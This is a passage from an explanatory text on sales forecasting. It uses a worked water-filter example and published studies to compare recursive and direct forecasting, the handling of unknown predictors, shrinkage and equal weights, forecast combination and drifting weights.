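The stepwise method from the 52-week test, which feeds each forecast back in as data, is called *recursive* or iterated forecasting. In *direct* forecasting, the firm fits a separate model for each horizon. For example, one model predicts sales six months ahead directly from today's sales.

For the filter firm, the recursive method estimates the 0.7 and squares it to get 0.49 for two months ahead. The direct method estimates the 0.49 by comparing months that are two months apart. With unlimited data and the right model, both methods would give the same number.

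The recursive method applies the firm's estimated weight again for each month ahead, so it also repeats any error in that weight. Green, Day and colleagues (2025) show in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* that the effect depends on both the weight and the horizon. If the filter firm uses 0.71 instead of 0.70, the error in the compounded weight is 0.015 at three months but less than 0.003 at twelve, because the compounded weight itself shrinks. If the true weight were 1, as in a random walk, the same initial error would grow to 0.13 by the twelfth month.

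Recursion does more harm when the model has the wrong form. Suppose that half the variance in the firm's recorded sales comes from counting error. Last month's record then predicts this month's less well, and the estimated weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35. Applying 0.35 three times gives a three-month weight of 0.04. But counting error halves the weight only once, however far apart the two records are, so a direct model would correctly find a weight of 0.17. When recorded sales are 200 above average, the recursive forecast for the third month adds 9 filters to the average and the direct forecast adds 34. Green and colleagues similarly found in simulations that measurement noise tends to favor direct forecasting, while shocks to the underlying quantity favor recursive forecasting.

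The direct method, however, has fewer examples to learn from in the same history. Two years of monthly sales contain 23 pairs of months that are one month apart but only 12 pairs that are a year apart.

Economic theorists have tended to recommend direct forecasting, arguing that simple models are never quite right. Marcellino and colleagues tested this on 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002 and found that recursive forecasts were usually more accurate. When both methods used the previous twelve months of data, the mean squared error of the direct forecasts was on average 1% higher at three months, 3% higher at twelve and 10% higher at 24. The extra estimation error in direct forecasting outweighed the benefit of protection against a wrong model, especially at longer horizons.

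Prices, wages and money were the exception. When the models used only the previous four months' values, direct forecasting had an average of 13% less squared error than recursive forecasting on these series twelve months ahead. The advantage disappeared when the models used the previous twelve months' values. The recursive forecasts were therefore worse because the models used too few past months, which a forecaster can fix without giving up recursion.

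Those series ran to more than 500 months, and few firms have sales records nearly that long. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, found in theory and in simulations that recursive forecasts do best when data are scarce and horizons long, as in most sales forecasting. But they also found that direct forecasts may do better when the model misstates how the series moves over time, and a firm with a short sales record has little chance of detecting such an error.

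Nonlinear models have a further problem, because putting an average input into a curved relationship doesn't give the average result. Suppose a warehouse can ship at most 1,200 units a month, and demand is equally likely to be 1,100 or 1,300. It will ship 1,150 on average, but a recursive model that feeds in the average demand of 1,200 will forecast shipments of 1,200. Petropoulos and colleagues say that forecasters often prefer the direct method for nonlinear models for this reason. They also describe a compromise, which is to make recursive forecasts and then fit a direct model to the errors in those forecasts.

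This preference isn't a safe rule either. Green and colleagues trained very small neural networks to forecast two steps ahead on a public benchmark series, repeating the exercise 50 times. The recursive networks had the lower average error, though their accuracy varied more from run to run. The winners of the M5 contest built LightGBM models of both kinds and averaged the results, as described in *Simple averaging of direct and recursive forecasts via partial pooling* (In and Jung, 2022).

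### Misses that all fall on one side

A firm with the right model will forecast too high about as often as too low. This remains nearly true when the firm has to estimate its average and its weight. *Finite-Sample Properties of Forecasts from the Stationary First-Order Autoregressive Model* (Bao, 2007) showed that for a series like the filter firm's, the average error is negligible once the history is reasonably long, whatever the distribution of the shocks.

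Chance can produce a run of bad months at the filter firm because about half of any shortfall remains two months later, so a weak spring is not unusual. After eight months, less than 6% remains. If the shocks are normally distributed, average monthly sales over a full year have a standard deviation of 85 units around a mean of 1,000, and a year averaging at least 300 units below that mean would occur about once in 5,000 years.

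In a random walk the shocks never fade, so after a drop in sales, a forecast made in January can be too high for the rest of the year. But the firm's next forecast starts from the new, lower level and is as likely to be too low as too high. With either kind of series, the chance that six one-month forecasts in a row all miss on the same side is 1 in 32. A firm that updates its forecast every month and has still over-forecast by 300 units a month for a year should look for a cause outside its model, such as a level shift.

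## What happens when the predictors' own future is unknown?

The water-filter firm has so far forecast from past sales alone, which it always has when it makes a forecast. Suppose instead that its sales depend on a housing index, because people buy filters when they move house. The index averages 100, and each point above or below that adds or removes 10 filters in the same month:

sales = 1,000 + 10 × (index − 100) + other causes

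The index has a standard deviation of 8 points, which corresponds to 80 filters in monthly sales. The other causes are unrelated to the index and produce variation in sales with a standard deviation of 60 filters. The variance of monthly sales is therefore 80² + 60² = 10,000, so their standard deviation is 100 filters, and the index explains 64% of the variance.

To forecast next June's sales with this model, the firm needs next June's index, which nobody has published yet. A *conditional forecast* uses the true future values of the predictors, and here it would have a typical error of 60 filters. An *unconditional forecast* uses only what the firm knew when it made the forecast, so its error also includes the effect of any error in the firm's forecast of the index.

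A good fit to past sales is evidence only about conditional forecasts, which assume the index is known, because the firm already has the index for every past month. A test on past data can mislead in the same way if the analyst uses index values from today's records that were not available at the time of the forecast.

### When forecasting a predictor makes things worse

The firm can forecast the index and put the result into its model, or it can leave the index out and forecast 1,000 every month.

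Leaving the index out amounts to assuming that it will be at its average of 100. This causes an error of 10 × (index − 100), which has a mean square of 10² × 8² = 6,400, or a typical size of 80 filters. If the firm uses a forecast of the index instead, the error is 10 × (index − forecast index). Suppose those forecasts typically miss by 9 points. The mean square is then 10² × 9² = 8,100, or a typical size of 90 filters. With the other causes included, the total error is typically 100 filters without the index and 108 with the forecast index. The sales forecast is therefore more accurate without the index, even though the index explains 64% of the variance in sales.

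The weight of 10 appears in both calculations and cancels out, which leaves a condition on the predictor alone. Forecasting it helps only if:

mean squared error of the predictor's forecast < variance of the predictor

A strong link with sales therefore doesn't make up for a poor forecast of the predictor. If each index point were worth 20 filters, the same poor forecast would add 180 filters of error, compared with 160.

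The economist Richard Ashley proposed this kind of check for outside economic variables in 1983, and forecasters call it Ashley's index. A firm has to estimate both quantities from a limited record, so a small difference between them may be due to chance. *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) offers three formal procedures for deciding whether it is, one based on their ratio, one on their difference and one on Bayesian methods.

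The condition is harder to meet at longer horizons. Suppose 80% of the index's departure from its average carries over from each month to the next. The table shows the typical error of the firm's sales forecast, in filters, for four ways of handling the index.

| Months ahead | True future index known | Index left out | Latest index value repeated | Departure shrunk by 20% a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
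| 1 | 60 | 100 | 78 | 77 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 | 99 | 91 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 114 | 98 |
| 12 | 60 | 100 | 125 | 100 |

Repeating the latest index value meets Ashley's condition for the first three months and fails it from the fourth month on. Keeping only the part of the departure that is expected to last is never worse than leaving the index out, but at six months it reduces the error by only 2 filters. The conditional error is 60 at every horizon, so a test that used the true index would make the model look equally accurate at all of them.

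The firm can produce the forecasts in the last column by direct forecasting from today's index, without forecasting the index itself. The weight on today's index is 8 filters per point for one month ahead, 5 for three months and less than 1 for twelve. The method works better when the predictor changes well before sales do.

### The tire supplier's indicators

Sagaert and colleagues used this approach for the tire supplier. They had four monthly series of raw-material sales for passenger-car and truck tires in the United States and Europe. They had good reason to expect economic figures to lead these sales, because when an economy picks up, trucks carry more goods, their tires wear out faster, and the owners replace them some time later.

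The models started with 66 months of data, from January 2007 to June 2012, which included the collapse in sales at the end of 2008. The team then ran a rolling-origin test at horizons of one to twelve months.

The model could use every indicator at twelve delays, from one month to twelve, which made 814,212 possible inputs. A one-month forecast can use all of them. A five-month forecast can use only delays of five months or more, because shorter ones would require figures that don't exist yet. That leaves 542,808 inputs. A twelve-month forecast can use only the twelve-month delay, which leaves 67,851 inputs, one per indicator.

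The most accurate version started from a shorter list of 1,082 indicators. The researchers had interviewed the company's supply chain manager about what drives sales and kept only the indicators that matched keywords from the interview. A form of regression that sets most weights to exactly zero then reduced the list to about 15 inputs for the one-month forecast and 10 for the twelve-month forecast.

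The table gives average percentage errors. The company's own method was Holt-Winters, a form of exponential smoothing that always includes a trend and a seasonal pattern. "Automatic smoothing" is a program that chooses which of these to include.

| Months ahead | Company's method | Automatic smoothing | Selected indicators | Selected indicators, true future values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 13.1% |
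| 3 | 13.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 12.1% |
| 6 | 17.3% | 15.3% | 13.4% | 12.8% |
| 9 | 21.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 25.2% | 18.5% | 19.2% | 15.7% |
| 12 | 24.0% | 16.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% |
| All twelve horizons | 18.6% | 15.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |

The indicator model's error stayed near 13% for the first six months and then rose to 22.5% at twelve months. From the tenth month on, smoothing was more accurate, although it used only past sales. At twelve months, even the naive forecast had a lower error than the indicator model, at 16.2%.

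Sagaert and colleagues explain that an indicator leading sales by a quarter is easier to find than one leading by a year. New passenger-car registrations, among the indicators the model selected most often, led sales by one to four months. For longer horizons, the regression often used an older value of an indicator it had already selected.

The indicators were still useful for ordering raw materials, because the indicator model's error four to six months ahead was about two percentage points lower than automatic smoothing's. The supplier could have used smoothing for the rest of the annual plan.

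Economic indicators account for little of the reported 18.8% gain over the company's method. Switching to automatic smoothing would have cut the overall error from 18.6% to 15.3%, and the indicators reduced it only to 15.1%. The four series showed no significant trend, so Holt-Winters was probably projecting growth or decline that wasn't there. That would explain why it was the most accurate method one month ahead but did so badly by the tenth month, since an error in the trend grows with each month forecast.

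The differences between models at a single horizon are uncertain. Errors dipped at seven and eight months, to 11.5% and 12.8% for the indicator model, largely because one of the four series happened to be easy to forecast at those horizons. The manager's advice had mixed effects. The version that searched all 67,851 indicators had a slightly higher error overall, at 15.6%, but a lower error at twelve months, at 18.2% compared with 22.5% for the shorter list. With so many indicators and so few months of sales, some of the matches in either version were probably coincidental.

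The test also favored the indicators somewhat, because it treated each month's figures as available when the month ended. Statistical agencies usually publish them weeks later and often revise them.

### What the true future values would have added

Sagaert and colleagues reran the same regression with the true later values of every indicator to measure how much not knowing them reduced accuracy. This conditional version could use short delays between indicators and sales even for a twelve-month forecast. Its overall error was 13.8%, against 15.1% for the unconditional version, and it was more accurate at every horizon except seven months.

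The unconditional model's error rose by 9 points between the one-month and twelve-month forecasts. With the indicators' actual values, it rose by about 5 points, so not knowing those values accounts for a little under half of the increase.

The other half needs a different explanation, because the conditional model's inputs were as up to date at twelve months as at one. Perhaps the weights, fitted on data that ended a year earlier, no longer suited the market. The twelve-month forecasts also covered only the later part of the test period, which may have been harder to predict. Even with perfect knowledge of the economy, the model's error a year ahead was 18.3%, compared with 16.0% for smoothing.

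A simpler model, which used only the indicator from the manager's list that had the highest correlation with past sales, did worse still. Its overall error was 20.3% without the future values and 23.5% with them. Sagaert and colleagues attribute the higher error with future values to overfitting. With the true future values, the model could use whichever indicator and delay had matched past sales most closely, but that match did not last. A predictor can therefore fail because the firm cannot forecast it or because its past relation to sales does not hold.

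### Inputs the firm sets itself

Plan variables do not need to be forecast. If a shop has fixed its promotions for the next eight weeks and keeps to the plan, its error in predicting them is zero, so these variables easily meet Ashley's condition.

Until recently, many pretrained models could not use this information. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2025) describes a successor to Chronos-Bolt that reads other series directly. The user supplies past sales, past values of each predictor and any future values already known, and the model marks unknown future values as missing. Some layers of the network compare different dates within one series, and others compare different series at the same date. This lets the model estimate from a firm's own history how its promotions have affected sales, without retraining.

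Ansari and colleagues tested the model on 17 retail tasks with horizons from two weeks to a year, and it was more accurate than two leading pretrained models. One task was to forecast 13 weeks of sales at Rossmann, a European drugstore chain. Given only past sales, the model produced an almost flat line with a wide uncertainty band. When it also had the dates of promotions, holidays and closures, its forecast followed the real peaks and dips. The researchers chose this example because it showed the largest gain among the retail tasks, so it isn't typical.

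*t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the typical gain by comparing the same pretrained network's forecasts on each task with and without the extra inputs. The *skill score* in the table is the percentage by which the forecasts reduced error compared with the seasonal naive forecast.

| Extra inputs | Tasks | Skill without them | Skill with them | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
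| Future values known | 30 | 36.7 | 43.0 | 19 |
| Only past values known | 12 | 32.9 | 35.6 | 9 |

Knowing the predictors' future values reduced the error by about 10%, from 63.3% of the naive forecast's error to 57.0%. Past values alone reduced it by about 4%. The two groups contain different tasks, many of them outside retail, so the comparison is rough. The predictors also made 11 of the 30 forecasts in the first group worse, by up to 15%.

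In retail, the known inputs cut the error on daily Rossmann sales by 43%, though part of that must come from knowing which days the shops would be shut. On the weekly and monthly Walmart sales from M5, prices, calendar events and food-stamp days changed the error by less than 2% in either direction. Holidays and food-stamp days shift purchases from one day to another, and much of that shift cancels out in a weekly or monthly total. The M5 data also contain no promotion calendar.

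On the 42 tasks with extra inputs of either kind, Meyer and colleagues ranked TimesFM-3.0 first, with a skill score of 48.2, and Chronos-2 second, with 47.0. Their own larger model, t0-beta, scored 46.2.

Some known inputs are forecasts. When Meyer and colleagues used the grid operator's forecasts of the next day's demand and of its wind and solar power to predict German electricity prices, the error fell by 51%. Forecasts of tomorrow's weather and electricity use are accurate enough to meet Ashley's condition, but forecasts of them for a day next year would not be.

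Timing matters as well. Shifting the two electricity inputs by 16 hours roughly doubled the error, which removed almost all of the gain. A shop that enters a promotion in its forecast and then runs it a week late would probably have a similar problem.

Conditional forecasts are also useful when nobody knows the predictor's future. In an extended version of the *Chronos-2* paper, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026) gave the model three invented scenarios for one shop's future customer numbers, which stayed at the average, were 20% higher or were 20% lower. The sales forecasts rose and fell accordingly. A planner can use such a forecast to estimate how much stock the shop would need if customer numbers fell by 20%, but not how likely that fall is. In another trial, they entered a permanent promotion, which the shop had never tried. The model forecast high sales with a much wider uncertainty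 band.

The Rossmann example assumes that the chain has settled its promotions 13 weeks ahead, slightly further than merchants usually plan. For any later week, a retailer has to guess its own promotions, perhaps by assuming it will repeat last year's. Those guesses have to meet Ashley's condition, as a forecast of the economy would.

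## How do analysts set weights, and do fitted weights beat simple ones?

So far the water-filter firm has known that each point of the housing index adds 10 filters to sales. A real firm has to estimate such weights, often from a few years of monthly records. The methods range from regression to asking an expert. Surprisingly often, giving every predictor the same weight works about as well as these methods. Fitted weights do better when the record is long and stable, or when some predictors matter far more than others.

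### Least squares and correlated predictors

The standard method, *least squares*, picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors over the firm's history. With a single predictor, this gives:

weight = covariance of the predictor and sales ÷ variance of the predictor

The weight is only an estimate. The housing index has a standard deviation of 8 points, and the variation in sales due to other causes has a standard deviation of 60 filters. With 60 months of data, the standard error of the weight is 60 ÷ (8 × √60), or about 1.0. The firm's estimate would usually fall between 9 and 11, which is accurate enough for most purposes.

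Estimates become much less reliable when predictors move together. Suppose that sales respond to two indexes, home sales and mortgage approvals, and that each point of either is worth 5 filters. Both have a standard deviation of 8 points, and their correlation is 0.95. Compared with uncorrelated predictors, the variance of each estimated weight is larger by a factor of:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.95²) = 10.3

The standard error rises from 1.0 to 3.1, so the firm could easily estimate weights of 8 and 2 instead of 5 and 5. Least squares can separate the two effects only in months when the indexes differ, and the indexes are typically within 2.5 points of each other.

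The firm can still estimate the sum of the two weights well, with a standard error of about 1.0, so the mistaken weights cause little forecast error as long as the indexes keep moving together. But if lending rules change and home sales rise 10 points while mortgage approvals stay flat, the firm will forecast 80 extra filters instead of 50. Such a change is more likely over a longer forecast horizon.

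### Shrinkage

Shrinkage accepts a small bias in the weights in return for less random error. The two common versions add a penalty for large weights to the quantity that least squares minimizes:

- **Ridge regression** minimizes: sum of squared errors + λ × sum of squared weights
- **The LASSO** minimizes: sum of squared errors + λ × sum of absolute weights

Analysts first put the predictors on a common scale, usually by dividing each by its standard deviation, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units. A larger λ shrinks the weights more. Analysts usually choose λ by testing several values on data they did not use for fitting.

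If the predictors are uncorrelated and the firm has T months of data, ridge regression multiplies every least-squares weight by T ÷ (T + λ). The LASSO moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, λ ÷ (2T), and stops at zero. Suppose least squares on 60 months of data gives weights of 50 and 5 filters per standard deviation. Ridge regression with λ = 15 reduces them to 40 and 4. The LASSO with λ = 1,200 reduces them to 40 and 0, which removes the weaker predictor from the model.

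The methods also treat correlated predictors differently. With the same λ of 15, ridge regression changes the firm's mistaken weights of 8 and 2 to 4.9 and 3.9, much closer to the true 5 and 5, because it shrinks the poorly determined difference between the weights far more than their well-determined sum. The LASSO subtracts the same amount from both weights, which preserves the difference. A penalty just strong enough to remove the mortgage index leaves the home-sales index with a weight of 6.

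The LASSO therefore suits a firm that wants a short list of predictors, like the tire supplier, which used it to choose among its many economic indicators. But when two indicators are nearly interchangeable, which one stays on the list may be a matter of chance.

### Prior beliefs in marketing-mix models

A *marketing-mix model* is a regression that estimates how much each kind of advertising, along with price and promotions, contributes to sales. Firms often raise their television, search and poster budgets at the same time, for example before Christmas, so these predictors are highly correlated. Least squares may then give one of them a negative weight, which would imply that this kind of advertising reduces sales.

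In a Bayesian version, the analyst starts with a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each weight, chosen before looking at the sales data. The prior may come from earlier campaigns or from an experiment in which the firm advertised in only some regions. If both the prior and the estimate from the data follow normal distributions, the combined weight is an average of the two, each counted in proportion to 1 ÷ its variance.

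Suppose the sales data suggest that $1,000 of television advertising sells 8 filters, with a standard error of 4, and a regional experiment suggests 3, with a standard error of 2. The experiment gets four times the weight, so the combined estimate is 4 filters, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

Ridge regression is a special case of Bayesian regression in which every weight has a normal prior centered on zero. A prior based on real evidence about a channel is usually better than one centered on zero effect. But when the sales data contain little information, the fitted weights stay close to the priors, so two analysts who choose different priors can get different weights from the same records. Rerunning the model with different priors shows how much the weights depend on the data.

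### Boosted trees have no single weight

In a boosted-tree model, the effect of a price cut may depend on the item, the store and the week, so no single number describes it. Analysts instead measure how much the model relies on an input by removing it and seeing how the forecasts change.

When Iyer and Dabbeeru set all prices to their regular level, LightGBM's error for single items in single stores rose by 0.168 on soft drinks, 0.037 on analgesics and 0.001 on the Walmart goods. They also shuffled the dates of each input, so that a promotion, for example, ran just as often but in the wrong weeks. In 43 of 46 cases across LightGBM and the world model, the error moved in the same direction as when they removed the input.

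A tree model can also rely on an input that is useless for new cases. LightGBM normally receives a label identifying each item, from which it can learn that item's usual behavior. Iyer and Dabbeeru withheld a fifth of the items from training, then used the model to forecast their sales. Because it had not seen these items' labels before, LightGBM forecast only 66% to 93% of actual sales, depending on the data set. Without the label, it forecast 85% to 105%. But removing the label made it less accurate on items it had seen in training, in all five data sets. How much a model should rely on the label therefore depends on how much the product range will change before the forecast period.

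Tree models have their own kind of shrinkage. The *learning rate* adds only a fraction of each new tree's correction, and limits on the number of branches stop a tree from fitting a few unusual sales. These settings are easy to overfit too, as Iyer and Dabbeeru found when they tuned LightGBM.

### When a real predictor deserves zero weight

A predictor can truly affect sales and still make the forecast worse, because estimating its weight adds error. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2021), in *Selecting a Model for Forecasting*, work out when this happens. Take a model with two predictors whose future values the firm knows, and consider dropping the weaker one:

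- Dropping it adds to the mean squared error: (true weight)² × (predictor's variance) × (1 − ρ²)
- Keeping it adds approximately: (variance of the other causes) ÷ T

ρ is the correlation between the two predictors, and T is the number of observations. The 1 − ρ² appears because the remaining predictor captures part of the dropped one's effect. Setting the two losses equal and taking square roots gives a simple rule, which is to drop the predictor if its true weight is smaller than the standard error of its estimated weight. An earlier presentation by Castle and colleagues gives the exact condition for dropping it, which is that the squared ratio of the true weight to that standard error must be at most T ÷ (T + 2), or 0.97 with 60 months of data.

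With five years of data, adding an index that is unrelated to the filter firm's other predictor improves the forecast only if each point of the index adds at least about 1 filter to sales. If the correlation between the two predictors is 0.95, each point has to add at least 3.1 filters. Suppose mortgage approvals have that correlation with home sales and truly add 2 filters per point. The firm then forecasts better by leaving approvals out and letting the weight on home sales rise by 1.9. It would need about twelve years of data before including approvals improved the forecast.

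The firm doesn't know a predictor's true weight, so it has to use the estimate to decide whether to keep the predictor. The usual statistic is t, the estimated weight divided by its standard error. Estimation error adds about 1 to the average value of t², so a predictor at the break-even point has an average t² of about 2. Castle and colleagues therefore suggest keeping a predictor when t² exceeds 2, which is equivalent to a significance test at the 16% level. The 5% test that scientists commonly use requires a t² of about 3.8, so it would discard more predictors that help the forecast.

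*Selecting a Model for Forecasting* calculates how much each policy changes mean squared error, compared with always keeping the predictor, when there are 50 observations. The table gives the results.

| True weight ÷ its standard error | Always drop | Keep if it passes a 5% test | Keep if it passes a 16% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.9% | −1.8% | −1.6% |
| 1 | +0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | +6.0% | +2.7% | +1.6% |
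| 3 | +15.8% | +2.3% | +0.8% |
| 4 | +29.5% | +0.6% | +0.1% |

Keeping one useless predictor raises the expected squared error by about 2%, while dropping a strong one can raise it by almost 30%, so a lenient test for keeping predictors is safer. But leniency becomes riskier when there are many candidates, because more useless predictors can get in. Twenty of them in a model with 60 months of data would raise the error by at least a third. In simulations with 15 candidates, Castle and colleagues found support for a somewhat stricter test, at about the 10% significance level.

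The calculation assumes that the firm knows the predictor's future values. If it has to forecast them too, even a model with exactly the right predictors may not forecast best. In the simulations, such a model was the most accurate in only 4 of 14 cases.

### Experts and equal weights

Managers often set weights by judgment. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that experts are good at choosing predictors and bad at combining them. His paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated how severe the disease was overall. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

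Dawes compared several ways of weighting the same predictors. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where higher is better. Equal weighting means putting the predictors on a common scale, giving each the sign that experts expect, and adding them up. The regression column gives the correlation for people who were not in the sample used to fit the weights.

| Outcome predicted | Expert or student judges | Random weights, correct signs | Equal weights | Regression |
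|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of 861 psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time and beat regression in the two smaller samples. Even random weights with the correct signs did better than the judges. Regression won only with the psychiatric patients, where it had 78 patients for each of its 11 predictors, compared with nine students per predictor for the grades.

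Simulations that Dawes cites suggest regression needs 15 to 20 observations per predictor before it predicts new cases better than equal weights do. By that standard, a firm with five years of monthly sales can fit weights for three or four predictors. The threshold is rough because it also depends on how strongly the predictors are related to the outcome and to each other.

Equal weights work this well because moderate changes in the weights often have little effect on the prediction. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though the weights are reversed. If X and Y have a correlation of 0.95, the two sums have a correlation of 0.99. So when predictors are highly correlated, their individual weights are hard to estimate, but errors in those weights often have little effect on the prediction as long as the predictors keep moving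 together. Einhorn and Hogarth (1975), whom Dawes cites, analyzed the comparison with equal weights mathematically.

Later work on elections found a similar pattern. In *Improving Forecasts Using Equally Weighted Predictors* (2015), Andreas Graefe reworked nine published models of American presidential elections. Equal weights gave a lower error than the original regression weights in six of the nine.

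Correlation measures whether a method puts cases in roughly the right order, which is what a university needs when it chooses among applicants. A firm that uses a sales forecast to order stock also needs to know how many units it will sell. It can still use equal weights, but it has to estimate from past sales how many extra units to expect for a given rise in the combined score.

Equal weights also fail when one predictor matters much more than another. Suppose the filter firm has 60 months of data and two uncorrelated predictors on a common scale. Estimating each separate weight adds 3,600 ÷ 60 = 60 to its mean squared error, so fitting both adds 120. Using equal weights adds 60 for the single scale factor, plus half the squared difference between the true weights:

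- If the true weights are 50 and 40 filters, equal weights add 60 + 50 = 110 and narrowly win.
- If the true weights are 80 and 10 filters, equal weights add 60 + 2,450 = 2,510 and lose badly.

A shop that gave the weather the same weight as a half-price promotion would probably make the second kind of mistake. With more predictors, separate weights are harder to fit, but it is also more likely that some predictors hardly matter.

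### The forecast combination puzzle

Firms can also weight whole forecasts, for example by averaging the outputs of two models. Petropoulos and colleagues report that the best entries in the M4 competition combined several methods. They add that combining is more valuable when the methods differ enough that their errors are not highly correlated.

Take two unbiased forecasts with independent errors, one with a standard deviation of 100 units and the other with 120. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is:

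120² ÷ (100² + 120²) = 0.59

The other forecast gets a weight of 0.41, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 76.8, compared with 78.1 for equal weights. Both combinations improve greatly on the better forecast alone, and almost all of that improvement comes from averaging rather than from the exact weights.

The firm has to estimate the best weight from past errors. If its estimate is more than 0.09 above or below the best weight of 0.59, the combined forecast is less accurate than a simple average. With twelve past errors from each forecast, the estimate would typically be off by about 0.14. The firm would need about 29 independent errors from each before it could expect fitted weights to be more accurate than a simple average.

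For twelve-month forecasts, collecting that many could take decades, because overlapping forecasts hardly count as independent.

Forecasters call the strong record of simple averages the *forecast combination puzzle*. Smith and Wallis (2009), cited by Iyer and Dabbeeru, attribute it to error in estimating the weights. This is plausible in the example because fitting can gain at most 1.3 units, so even a modest estimation error cancels the gain.

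The gain is much larger when the forecasts differ more in accuracy. If the standard deviations of their errors are 100 and 300, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.1, which give an error of 95. Equal weights give 158, much worse than the 100 from the better forecast alone. With independent errors, a simple average is less accurate than the better forecast once the other forecast's typical error is more than about 1.7 times as large.

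A simple average can also do worse than the better forecast when the two forecasts' errors are highly correlated. With a correlation of 0.9 in the original example, the average has an error of 107, compared with 100 for the better forecast alone. The theoretical best weights, 1.29 and −0.29, reduce the error only to 99. Few planners would subtract part of a reasonable forecast for a 1% improvement, and the firm couldn't estimate those weights reliably anyway.

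### Fitted and equal weights on grocery sales

Iyer and Dabbeeru compared fitted weights with equal weights for combining three forecasts, which came from LightGBM, the world model, and TimesFM with the plan of prices and promotions. They fitted the weights on earlier test periods and applied them to the next, making 39 comparisons across nine data sets.

| What they fitted the weights to | Fitted weights won | Equal weights won | No clear difference |
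|---|---|---|---|
| Error on single items in single stores | 14 | 7 | 18 |
| Error averaged over all levels, from single items to chain totals | 8 | 16 | 15 |

The amount of data may explain why the results reversed. Each period includes thousands of item-store combinations, which provide many errors for estimating three weights. But the averaged measure gives the one chain total as much influence as all the single items together. Weights fitted to that measure therefore depend heavily on a few series, where one unusual month can change the estimates.

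Even for single items, the fitted weights averaged 0.38 for LightGBM and 0.31 for each of the other two, close to a third each. The weights and the gains both varied between data sets. Fitted weights reduced the average error on bottled juice from 0.584 to 0.558 but increased it on soft drinks from 0.547 to 0.568. The largest reported gain was on frozen entrees, where the error fell from 0.401 to 0.336. Part of that gain may be an artifact, because no weights could be fitted for the first test period, so the two averages may cover different weeks.

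The evidence for combining the models is stronger than the evidence for any particular weights. Iyer and Dabbeeru compared an equal-weight average of LightGBM and the world model with LightGBM alone 240 times. The average was clearly more accurate in 106 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 18. Against the world model alone, the counts were 109 and 22.

The advantage also held a year ahead. When both models forecast all 52 weeks directly, their average was clearly more accurate than LightGBM in 30 of 72 comparisons and clearly less accurate in 6. On later periods that the researchers had kept out of their final runs, the average was the most accurate of the three on only three of eight data sets, but never the least accurate. The average is therefore useful to a firm that cannot tell in advance which model will do best.

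### Weights that go out of date

All these calculations assume that the true weights stay the same. If the weights drift, a longer record makes the estimates more precise but also includes more months in which the weights were different. Analysts therefore often give older months less influence. In discounted least squares, for example, each month might count 5% less than the month after it.

Suppose the filter firm has five years of data, and a year ago the effect of a one-point rise in the housing index fell from 10 extra filters sold to 6. The table compares four ways of estimating this weight. The typical error combines the bias from including months before the change with random estimation error.

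| Months used | Average estimate after the change | Typical error after the change | Typical error if nothing had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60, counted equally | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| All 60, each counting 5% less than the next | 8.1 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| All 60, each counting 10% less than the next | 7.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Last 12 only | 6.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Discounting older months reduces the error if the weight has changed, but makes the estimate less precise if it hasn't. Drift also weakens the advantage of a long record, because a firm that discounts by 5% a month never gets more information than 39 equally weighted months would provide.

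Results from grocery data fit this pattern only loosely. Iyer and Dabbeeru trained LightGBM on different lengths of history, and its error was lower with the longest history than with one year on all eight data sets. Most of the gain came early, and going from two years to five on the six Dominick's categories reduced the error on four and raised it on two, mostly by small amounts.

Analysts can also use discounting to weight whole forecasts. Fildes and colleagues report that Aye, Balcilar, Gupta and Majumdar (2015) compared 26 ways to forecast South Africa's total retail sales. No single model was best in all conditions. Combinations did better, especially one that gave more weight to models with small recent errors, and the combinations' accuracy depended little on the horizon or the business cycle. National sales are much smoother than a single firm's, which probably makes a model's recent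 accuracy a better guide to its future accuracy.

Sudden changes are harder to handle than gradual ones. A useless predictor that the firm has kept by chance does little damage while it stays near its average. But if its estimated weight is 1 filter per point and the predictor jumps by 40 points, every forecast will be off by 40 filters until the firm re-estimates the weight.

When a predictor that affects the outcome makes such a jump, how analysts forecast it matters more than which weights they choose. Castle and colleagues simulated this with 15 candidate predictors. Eight of them affected the outcome, and their averages suddenly rose by four standard deviations. The table gives the mean squared error of three methods when predictors are selected with a 5% test.

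| Method | No shift | Forecast made just before the shift | Forecast made one period later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume predictors return to their past average | 1.6 | 17.6 | 40.4 |
| Start from the predictors' latest values | 2.1 | 18.8 | 3.9 |
| Average of three other methods | 1.5 | 17.8 | 18.0 |

None of the methods could anticipate the shift, and replacing the 5% test with a 16% test changed these errors by about 1% or less. One period later, the effect of the shift was still growing, and the method that started from the latest values was far more accurate than the others. The simple average, which had been the best of the three in calm conditions, did much worse than that method because it still gave equal weight to forecasts that had not adjusted to the shift.

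## What does a left-out variable do to a forecast?

Every sales model leaves out something that affects sales. The omission distorts the weights on the remaining predictors, which can badly mislead a manager who uses the model to judge a price change. The forecasts usually stay reliable while the old correlations last. But if the average of the omitted variable shifts, the forecasts err in the same direction month after month, and a longer horizon leaves more time for such a shift.

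### Distorted weights

Suppose the water-filter firm's sales depend on its own price as well as on the housing index:

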